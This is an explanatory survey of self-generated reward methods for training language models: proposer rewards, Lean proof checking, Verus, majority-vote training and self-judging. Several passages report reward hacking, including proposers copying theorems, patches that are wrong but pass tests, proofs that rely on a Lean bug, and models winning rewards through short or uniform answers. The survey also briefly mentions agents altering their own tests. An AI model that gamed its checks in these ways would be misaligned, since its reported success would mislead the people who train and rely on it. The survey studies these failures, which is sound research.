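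AZR's proposer reward may do little to prevent this, since it measures only difficulty. A puzzle that requires multiplying two long numbers by hand could have a success rate of two in eight and still teach nothing useful elsewhere. In Zhao and colleagues' original experiments, training only the solver lowered the general 7-billion-parameter model's overall score by just 1.4 points.

*CompassPlay* (2026) proposes a different reward, which estimates how much a puzzle would help the solver make progress on a chosen set of reference problems. The estimate uses *gradients*. A gradient is a list of numbers that describes how the model's error on an example would change if each of its parameters changed slightly, and training uses it to decide which way to move the parameters. If g is the gradient for the puzzle and g_ref the gradient for the reference problems, the proposer's reward is the cosine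 of the angle between them:

r = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The reward is close to 1 when learning the puzzle would change the model in nearly the same direction as learning the reference problems. It is 0 when the two directions are unrelated and negative when they conflict. A puzzle can receive this reward only if the solver sometimes solves it and sometimes fails.

Averaged over three runs, accuracy with this reward was 1.5 points higher than AZR's in programming and 2.7 points higher in mathematics, though the mathematics gain was about as large as the variation between runs. The gradients also take extra computing time, and with roughly equal computing time the advantage shrank to about one point in programming and 0.7 in mathematics. A single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0 in mathematics, slightly above the 47.7 that AZR averaged with its own proposer reward.

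The improvement also brings back a human reference, a set of 32 mathematics problems with correct solutions. A version for formal mathematics instead uses the solver's own checked proofs and shows the proposer the theorem that each one proves. The proposer learned to copy these theorems, and at one point 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. They earned a high reward because a copied theorem has nearly the same gradient as the original. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem differed from the original reduced copying to below 0.5%.

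### Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

Most of AZR's puzzles are about what an existing program does, which can be checked by running it. Programmers more often need to write a program that does what someone wants, and running it on a few inputs gives only partial evidence that it does. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9]. A function that always returns the last number passes both. AZR's induction puzzles have the same weakness, since two programs that behave differently on other inputs can both match every hidden input-output pair.

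Gupta and Joshi collect figures from several audits of programming tests. HumanEval is a widely used set of short Python problems. When auditors expanded its tests 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9%. They also found errors in 11% of the reference solutions. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that stricter tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong, so the stricter tests had also rejected correct programs.

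Tests for real software also miss some errors. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix bugs from existing software projects by writing patches that pass the projects' tests. An automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed for 28.5% of the tasks in a sample, or 18.4% when it had only one attempt per task. Because the attacker was deliberately searching for such patches, ordinary attempts to fix the bugs would presumably produce them less often.

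Language models can write additional tests to catch incorrect code, but those tests may reject correct code instead. In the same audit, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to fill the gaps rejected the correct patch.

Faulty tests do not always ruin training. In an MBPP experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, gaps in the tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps, so the model apparently did not learn to exploit the gaps. In another experiment, which added random errors to test results, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Accuracy reached 20.8% with clean rewards, 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. Agents that alter their tests pose a separate danger, which these experiments do not address.

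Fixing the 18 worst test suites in the MBPP experiment removed about half of the false positives. But most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could test, so showing that a program is correct for all of them requires a proof.

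## AlphaProof, where a proof checker decides what is correct

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, provided that every step is valid. Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and rely on colleagues to find mistakes. A *formal proof* is written in a programming language so that a computer can check each step. Lean is one such language and includes a checker. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, learned to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning. Lean determined whether a proof was correct, much as the rules of chess determined whether AlphaZero had won a game.

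### What Lean checks

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line states the theorem that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. P and Q stand for any two claims, ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". The second line is the proof, which takes a proof of P (hp) and a proof of Q (hq) and returns them in the opposite order.

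In Lean, a statement specifies what kind of object would prove it. A proof of Q ∧ P must be a pair containing a proof of Q followed by a proof of P. A part of Lean called the kernel checks that the proof has this form. If the second line ended in ⟨hp, hq⟩, the kernel would reject the theorem because the pair would have a proof of P where a proof of Q belongs. The kernel requires no answer key and checks long proofs the same way as short ones.

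People usually write long proofs with *tactics* instead, which are short commands that build the proof step by step. After each tactic, Lean displays what remains to be proved. Here, "intro h" assumes that P and Q are true, and "simp [h]" uses that assumption to finish the proof.

### How AlphaProof learns

In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat proving a theorem as a one-player game in which each tactic is a move. A neural network reads the proof state that Lean displays, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search algorithm adapted from AlphaZero tries these tactics in Lean and follows the most promising ones until it finds a proof or runs out of computing time.

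Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proof, and AlphaProof then counts only the longest part. If one part takes three more tactics and the other takes seven, the score from that point is −7, not −10. This encourages AlphaProof to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. AlphaProof learns only from attempts that Lean has accepted, so Lean determines what counts as success and the penalty merely favours shorter proofs.

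Every chess game starts from the same position, but a system learning to prove theorems needs many different problems to start from, and people have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language. The researchers therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate problems into Lean, beginning with about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. The model translated about 1 million problems in multiple ways, producing about 80 million formal statements.

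Experts checked the translations of 50 Olympiad problems and judged 60% of them correct overall, with 81.3% in algebra but only 33.3% in combinatorics. The errors did little harm to training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement. AlphaProof randomly chooses whether to try to prove or disprove a statement, and learns from both proofs and disproofs. If a translation leaves out a condition and makes a true theorem false, AlphaProof can still learn from disproving it.

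AlphaProof relied more on human references than AlphaZero did. Before any reinforcement learning, its network trained on a large body of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a human-written library of formal mathematics. Those steps are demonstrations, and they still made up a tenth of the training examples during reinforcement learning.

### Training on variants of one problem

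When search alone fails, AlphaProof can continue training on the problem it is trying to solve. Gemini writes variants of the problem, including simpler versions, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. A program adds more, bringing the total to hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original. Nobody has to solve the variants beforehand, because Lean checks every attempt.

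The table shows the percentage of problems solved with different amounts of computing, measured in time on one of Google's TPU chips. The Olympiad problems exclude geometry, and the Putnam is an American university competition.

| Average computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes, search only | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 hours, search only | 43.7 | 39.4 |
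| 50 days, with variants | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 days, with variants | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The setup in the last row uses a thousand times as much computing as the 12-hour search and solves about 15 percentage points more of the Olympiad problems.

DeepMind also tried AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. For those that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and took two to three days on each. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of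 gold.

An AI can find such proofs without a formal checker. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes a 2025 test in which an OpenAI model wrote its proofs in ordinary language and, by the company's account, scored 35 points within the contest's time limits. But three former Olympiad winners had to grade those proofs, and no one could pay people to grade the millions of attempts AlphaProof made in training.

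### Programs that come with proofs

Formal proofs can also replace software tests. Verus checks programs in the language Rust against a *specification*, a mathematical description of the allowed inputs and the required output. If Verus accepts a program, the program meets its specification for every allowed input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used Verus for self-play with a 3-billion-parameter language model.

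Wilf and colleagues began with 274 specifications derived from human-written problems. A proposer reads examples labelled with how often the solver succeeds, then writes new specifications. The solver attempts each one ten times. Training uses at most one accepted program per specification, and the cycle repeats. Because Verus sometimes fails to verify a correct program, they chose a method that learns from accepted programs without penalising rejected ones.

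The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt in formal versions of MBPP and HumanEval. The first row is for AlphaVerus, an earlier method that gives a model worked examples but no further training.

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Training on the original specifications only | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | 25.3 | 16.2 |
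| The same, without checking solutions | 11.3 | 7.8 |

When the researchers trained on every solution, right or wrong, the new specifications brought no clear benefit on MBPP, and the HumanEval score fell below the score from training on the original set. The benchmarks are small, with 78 problems and 85 functions, but the scores are averages over five runs and the gap is wide.

Wilf and colleagues say a model cannot exploit the training signal, but that holds only if the specification is right. If a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and Verus would be correct to accept that program. The filter on new specifications checks that they are well formed, but not that they describe anything a programmer would want.

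### When the statement is wrong

Mathematical statements have the same weakness. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that Lean's kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the intended problem.

One example comes from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. A sequence has period N if shifting it by N places leaves it unchanged, so ABABAB... has periods 2, 4, 6 and so on. The translator wanted to state that N was the *smallest* period, and wrote that no number below N is a period. This condition fails for every sequence with a positive N, because zero is below N and shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it.

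The theorem therefore assumed something impossible. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can prove the theorem in a few steps without doing any combinatorics, and could prove the opposite conclusion just as easily. The kernel would be correct to accept either proof. Restricting the condition to numbers above zero fixes the statement.

Lean's arithmetic causes other errors. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0 and (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3. A translator who uses natural numbers where the problem needs integers can turn a true claim into a false one. A translation can also be easier to prove than the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an example from the Erdős problems database, which collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version of Problem 124 was easier than the question Erdős had intended, and people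 noticed the error only when Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof.

Their audit covered five widely used sets of Lean problems in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems in all. Automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with mechanical proof of a defect. Neither number is an error rate, because the audit counted overlapping versions separately and many findings are only warnings. Of the proven defects, 208 are in a single set of 325 problems. Most of those involve *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. If a problem file contains its own claim as an axiom, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing that axiom.

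Defective statements can make scores too low or too high. After the researchers corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, one prover solved three of them and another solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered scores on another set.

Language models are of limited help in finding such errors. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so people still had to review its warnings.

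Mistranslation matters more when a system uses proofs to judge answers to ordinary questions. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof check to make training by majority vote more stable. The system translates a question and a proposed answer into Lean, then tries to prove the result. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. However, it accepted 88.0% of all right answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. *JURY-RL* attributes the errors to translation and the steps around it, not to Lean's logic. Even with Lean's strict proof checking, the improvement over the judge in the accuracy of accepted answers was fairly modest.

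Software around the kernel can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug in one tactic could make an unfinished proof appear complete. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Three cases are too few to show that training taught the model to exploit the bug, but a reward based on the faulty check would have reinforced those proofs. Hubert and colleagues recheck each of AlphaProof's finished proofs in Lean and confirm that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

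### What readers can trust in 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many but not all of the proofs have Lean versions. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the rest could contain errors and promises to publish corrections as new versions.

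If a manuscript has a Lean proof, a reader can run it and inspect its axioms without following the argument. The reader still has to decide whether the formal statement and the definitions it uses express the problem in the manuscript's title. That is usually far less work than checking the proof by hand, but it requires knowing both Lean and the subject. Lean does not check any claims in the manuscript that go beyond the formal theorem.

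Without a Lean proof, readers depend on experts to check whether a result is correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had already acknowledged that research-level proofs are hard to verify without experts. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians have not confirmed the most famous claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. The number of manuscripts therefore doesn't show how many theorems have been proven.

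An earlier release, from August 2026, was easier to check. All ten of its results had Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) noted that none of the files contained "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. This rules out steps marked as missing, but the files could still contain an added axiom or a mistranslated statement. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped to formalise the proofs and that it takes responsibility for their correctness.

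### Which theorems are worth proving

Lean accepts the two-line theorem about P and Q just as it would accept a proof of a famous conjecture. AlphaProof's training ranked statements by "interestingness", but this meant only that a statement ranked highly if AlphaProof had rarely tried it, or had solved it on some attempts and failed on others. This ranking finds useful practice problems, whatever their mathematical importance. That importance came from the people who had thought the original million problems worth setting.

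People made similar choices about the 722 manuscripts. OpenAI gave its model the problems and published the results the company considered significant enough. An independent group of mathematicians advised the company on the release. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group believes publication is only the first step, because people still need time to understand the work and fit it into existing mathematics.

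Research also requires new concepts, whereas competition problems draw on a fairly fixed set. A mathematician who introduces a definition has to judge whether it will lead to useful results, and Lean cannot check that. Hubert and colleagues regard giving an AI a sense of mathematical taste or beauty as an open question.

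## Majority voting, where a model's agreement with itself stands in for truth

Python can check programs and Lean can check formal proofs, but most questions have no such checker. A model can still answer a question many times and count which answer comes up most often. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which uses this majority vote as a reward to train a model on test questions without giving it the answers.

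### How a vote becomes a reward

The model writes 64 answers to each question. A program extracts the final result from each answer and uses the most common result as the label. Answers that match the label score 1, the rest score 0, and GRPO compares the scores as usual. The program has to detect when two answers agree, which is easy for numbers but hard for code, since two correct solutions can look quite different.

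Suppose the model answers a question ten times. Three answers are 12, one is 15, and the other six are all different numbers. Majority voting would select 12, even though the correct answer is 15.

| Answer | Times given | Reward from the vote | Correct reward | Advantage from the vote | Advantage with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| 15 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
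| Six other numbers | 1 each | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The label is wrong, yet six of the ten rewards are right, because the six scattered answers are also wrong and correctly receive 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's errors were so scattered that its most frequent answer made up just 16.6% of its answers.

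The 92% is less impressive than it sounds. In the example, giving every answer a reward of 0 would be right nine times out of ten and would teach the model nothing. The AIME model began with an accuracy of 12.9%, so the same approach would have been right about 87% of the time. The few mistaken rewards also matter most, because in the example they make 12 more likely and the correct answer less likely.

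Zuo and colleagues report that training still raised the model's AIME accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2%, or from about four of the 30 problems to about twelve. Its average over four test sets rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although it lost 1.4 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In another run, the trained model's single answers were over 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority votes, so it had evidently done more than learn to repeat those votes.

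Some of the Qwen results may reflect memorization. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. But Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 also rose with majority-vote training, from 48.6% to 63.7%, so memorization cannot explain the whole effect.

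### Rewarding confidence

A method called Intuitor needs no vote. It rewards the model for being confident about each token, or piece of a word, as it writes. For an answer with T tokens, the reward is:

r = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

Here pₜ is the model's probabilities for the token at position t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. KL measures how far apart the two are. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the term is 0 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.25. It is 0.43 if one token has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 2.08 if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The term does not measure whether the answer is correct.

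Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested Intuitor's reward and three other confidence rewards on programming problems. Some brought early gains, and the best reached 16.6% accuracy at step 30, while training on real test results reached 15.4% at step 100. But the model then learned that short answers produced higher confidence, and average length fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to roughly 700–1,050 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 when test results supplied the reward. With Intuitor's reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

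### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues argue that majority-vote and confidence rewards *sharpen* a model, making its most likely answers even more likely, whether they are right or wrong.

Their derivation starts from a common form of training that penalises the model for moving too far from its current policy. If β is the strength of the penalty and the reward r stays fixed, the best possible new policy is:

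π*(y) = π(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In this formula, π(y) is the current probability of a response y, and Z is a number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Responses that reach the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their probabilities grow by a factor of exp(1/β) before the division by Z. All other responses have a reward of 0 and do not grow. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its new probability is:

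p* = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β). Suppose that factor is 2 and the model initially gives the majority answer, 12, with a probability of 0.3. The probability rises to 0.46, 0.63 and 0.77 over three rounds, and passes 0.99 within ten. A real training step achieves only part of this increase. He and colleagues therefore assume that each step makes the majority answer more likely and that the same answer keeps winning the vote, and they checked both assumptions experimentally. They conclude that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 and the probability of every other answer approaches 0, including the correct answer if it loses the first vote.

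They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct in only three cases. In the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its existing answer.

### Rise, collapse and small test sets

On a set of about 17,000 problems, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training with correct answers. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. When He and colleagues adjusted the batch size, the number of answers per question and other settings, they mostly changed the timing of the collapse. Even their most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in the extreme case, a model wins every vote by answering "0" to every problem.

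Other rewards fail differently. Rewarding the probability of a whole response favours short responses, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty favours repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting and Intuitor's reward declined most slowly in the comparison.

How soon training collapses depends heavily on the starting model. With majority voting, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. For a related Qwen model with extra training on worked reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout. Across seven models, the ones that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse to judge which models are worth training, since measuring it requires no labels.

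In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on earlier training. Qwen models improved on mathematics and science with rewards from their own outputs. Llama models did not, and neither did Qwen models on graph problems, which are rare in training text. A small Llama model began to improve only after the researchers trained it on more mathematical text and on worked reasoning.

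Training on a small set of problems usually doesn't collapse. Over 600 steps, He and colleagues saw stable training with 32 or 128 problems and collapse with 512 or more. A test such as the 2023 AMC, with 40 problems, is well within the safe range. He and colleagues suggest that a model can adjust to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. Their measurements are consistent with this, since after 600 steps the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting policy as the one trained on 32. Another likely reason is that the model soon gives the same answer every time to each of the 32 problems, so training stops by itself.

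He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority votes were wrong, and trained a model on those votes. The model's accuracy on other problems still improved, which is hard to explain by sharpening alone.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* argues that the sharpening account describes one question at a time, whereas training combines gradients from a whole batch of questions into one change to the model. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own answers accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the result of training depends on how the errors from many questions add up.

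If the errors that wrong labels add to the gradient point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel. A hundred such errors add up to about ten times the size of one. In a batch of B questions with a share ε of wrong labels, the total error grows as √(εB). The useful part of the gradient grows almost in proportion to B, because it points in much the same direction for many questions. In a large enough batch, the useful part is therefore larger than the total error, even if most of the labels are wrong.

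The researchers compared the gradients from majority votes with those from correct answers on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After they corrected for the random choice of questions, both gradients pushed each model in the same direction, within measurement error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

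Errors that follow a pattern do not cancel out. When the researchers reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the direction of the update stayed the same. When they reversed 20% based on answer length, the cosine between the update and the correct one fell to 0.29. Reversing 31% this way lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly the wrong way. Intuitor's reward had a cosine of 0.90, because it favours confident answers on every question.

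These findings help explain the early gains, but they give less reason to dismiss the collapse. The main training comparison covers only 20 steps of one model, whose majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with correct answers. The errors from successive steps were slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than random errors would. Over 1,000 steps, this accumulation could plausibly produce the collapse that He and colleagues observed.

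Average scores can hide lost abilities. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, but their average accuracy stayed level or rose because they became more reliable on the problems they could still solve.

### When the model also writes the questions

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines majority voting with a proposer that writes mathematics problems. The solver learns from its own majority answers. The proposer earns most when about half of the solver's answers agree with the majority:

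r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

where p is the share that agree. As in Absolute Zero, the aim is moderate difficulty. But a vote is less trustworthy when half the answers dissent, so the proposer is also steering towards problems with unreliable labels. Huang and colleagues used a stronger model to check the labels, and found that their accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

A proposer and solver can also come to share mistakes. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Dr. Zero, a system that trains models to answer questions by searching for information. Its proposer reads a document and writes a question with an answer, and the solver tries the question five times. The proposer earns a reward much like the one in Absolute Zero, except that the solver's answers are checked against the proposer's own answer instead of Python's output.

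Suppose the proposer misreads a date in a document. The solver trains on the wrong date and repeats the mistake when a later question draws on the same document. The system then treats the agreement between the two as evidence that the question was sound. Chen and colleagues call this "co-cheating", though they do not suggest that the models coordinate on purpose.

After training, GPT-6 Astra worked out reference answers from the documents, which were used to check how often both sides gave the same wrong answer. Between the first and third rounds, the share of comparisons in which this happened rose from 0.4% to 6.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.3% to 8.8% for a 9-billion-parameter model. GPT-6 Astra is also a language model, so it may have missed errors that it shares with these two models.

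Asking the same model six more times before accepting each question lowered the final rates only slightly, to 5.7% and 7.2%. A method called CrossFit worked better. It divides the documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on each. Each extra solver then scores only questions from the other group's documents, so it cannot have picked up the proposer's mistakes about them. The rates fell to 3.0% and 3.7%, and average accuracy on seven sets of questions rose by more than eight points at both sizes. Extra solvers brought almost no improvement when they trained on the same documents.

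### How much a little outside checking helps

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and shows that an external tool can correct it. The tool does not have to be very accurate. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which only 25 to 39% of the answers a tool approved were correct, yet weighting votes by its verdicts still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Throwing out every answer the tool rejected made results worse.

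According to Gupta and Joshi, training with JURY-RL's Lean check on majority answers, described in the previous section, matched training on correct answers for three models. One model averaged 35.40 over nine tests when trained with the proof check and 35.56 when trained on correct answers.

People can also label some of the problems. In another study in their survey, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random. Many of the random labels presumably went to problems where the vote was already right. Choosing the problems requires considerably fewer labels than labeling all of them, but the chosen fifth still depends on a human reference.

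### Coherence as a test of truth

A model's agreement with itself can also be measured within a single chain of reasoning. After each step, Zhang and colleagues checked which of several candidate answers the model found likeliest. In correct solutions, the final answer tended to become the likeliest early and stay that way. Rewarding this pattern brought a small Llama model to 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% for a version trained on correct answers. However, the model would earn just as much reward if it found a wrong answer likeliest from the first step to the last.

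Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for consistency inside the model. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one claiming that the answer is yes and the other that it is no. A small classifier, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity on each statement and gives a probability that it is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise:

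[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to both. Although no label shows which statement is true, the probe was on average 4% more accurate than the model's direct answers across six models and ten sets of questions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that many useless probes would score just as well. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the word "banana", a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 when the property is present, and do the reverse when it is absent. Both terms would be zero, even though the probe would detect only the property and not which answer is correct. In experiments, when the researchers added one of two irrelevant words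 at random to film reviews, the probe learned to detect the word instead of whether the review was positive. In another test, it learned to detect the stated opinion of a fictional character.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a whole set of labels that fit together. Their score for a set is:

α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

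The first part is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ for its example xᵢ from the rest of the set, and α sets its weight. The second part penalises contradictions, such as calling two solutions correct when they reach different answers to the same problem. Without this penalty, giving every example the same label would score well. The search begins with a few random labels, then repeatedly adds or changes one, repairs any contradictions and usually keeps the result if the score improves. Models trained on the resulting labels did about as well as models trained on correct ones at checking mathematical solutions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

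That is good evidence that a model can often tell true statements from popular false ones. But the method finds only distinctions that already stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues imagined a user who liked poems that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance at recovering this preference. Farquhar and colleagues' objection seems to apply here too, since labels for what a typical person would say could be just as predictable as labels for what is true.

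Consistency rules out some combinations of claims, but usually leaves more than one. Suppose a set of labels ranks answer A above B, B above C, and A above C. The reverse ranking is also consistent. At most one of the two can be right, and checking the labels against each other can't show which.

Agreement is better evidence when the sources could have erred independently. If two strangers report the same licence plate number, they are probably right, because two independent mistakes would rarely match. A model's 64 answers all come from the same parameters and training text. Arithmetic slips may lead to different wrong answers, as they did on the AIME, but a misconception learned from that text can win every vote.

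## Self-rewarding language models, where the model grades its own work

Majority voting requires answers that a program can match, and no two essays are the same. A program also can't run a piece of advice to test whether it is good, so something has to read the text and judge it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model to write the text and to judge it.

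### How a model scores its own replies

Each round starts with new requests, which a separate model writes by imitating human examples. The model in training writes four replies to each request. It then scores each reply from 0 to 5, following a written instruction to give one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Scores vary between readings, so the model scores each reply three times and takes the average.

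The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a pair, unless their scores are equal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favour the higher-scoring reply. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so a pair that scored 4.3 and 4.0 counts as much as one that scored 5 and 1. The updated model writes and scores the replies in the next round, so the scoring changes as training proceeds, whereas in ordinary RLHF the reward model stays fixed.

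Yuan and colleagues first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on human examples, then ran two rounds of this process. They used GPT-4 to compare successive versions on 256 requests. The first round's model won 55.5% of comparisons with its predecessor and lost 11.7%, and the second round's model won 47.7% and lost 12.5%. The rest were ties. The researchers also compared replies to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model wrote each reply, and saw the same trend.

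The model also became a slightly better judge, with the share of reply pairs it ranked the same way as human raters rising from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds. But the earlier training on human data had produced a larger improvement, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

Replies also grew to about 2.3 times their original length, which may explain some of the improvement, since judges tend to rate longer replies more highly. Win rates did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a later version in which the model also evaluates its own judgements, but notes that self-rewarding methods still perform poorly in mathematics.

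### Why judging can be easier than writing

The best argument for self-rewarding is that people and models can often recognise good work that they could not reliably produce. Someone who can't bake may still notice that a cake recipe leaves out the oven temperature. If 30% of a model's replies are good, the chance that at least one of four is good is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. If the model can recognise a good reply among the four, it can learn to write one that good on its first attempt.

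This fits the results of Yuan and colleagues, who think their training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. If the model lacks a fact, all four replies may be wrong, and the judge will lack that fact too.

Judging also gets harder as the model writing the answers improves. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the questions, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A self-rewarding model therefore has to improve as a judge at least as fast as its mistakes become more convincing.

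Experiments on revision show a similar limit. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. A judge that grades on those surface qualities would reward revisions even when they made the translation no more faithful.

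### Scoring against a list of criteria

Many newer systems give the judge a list of criteria for each question, called a *rubric*. The judge is often a separate, larger model. It decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and a common formula for the reward is:

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain. The rubric might give 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for using plain language. A reply that meets the first and last criteria earns 7/10, or 0.7.

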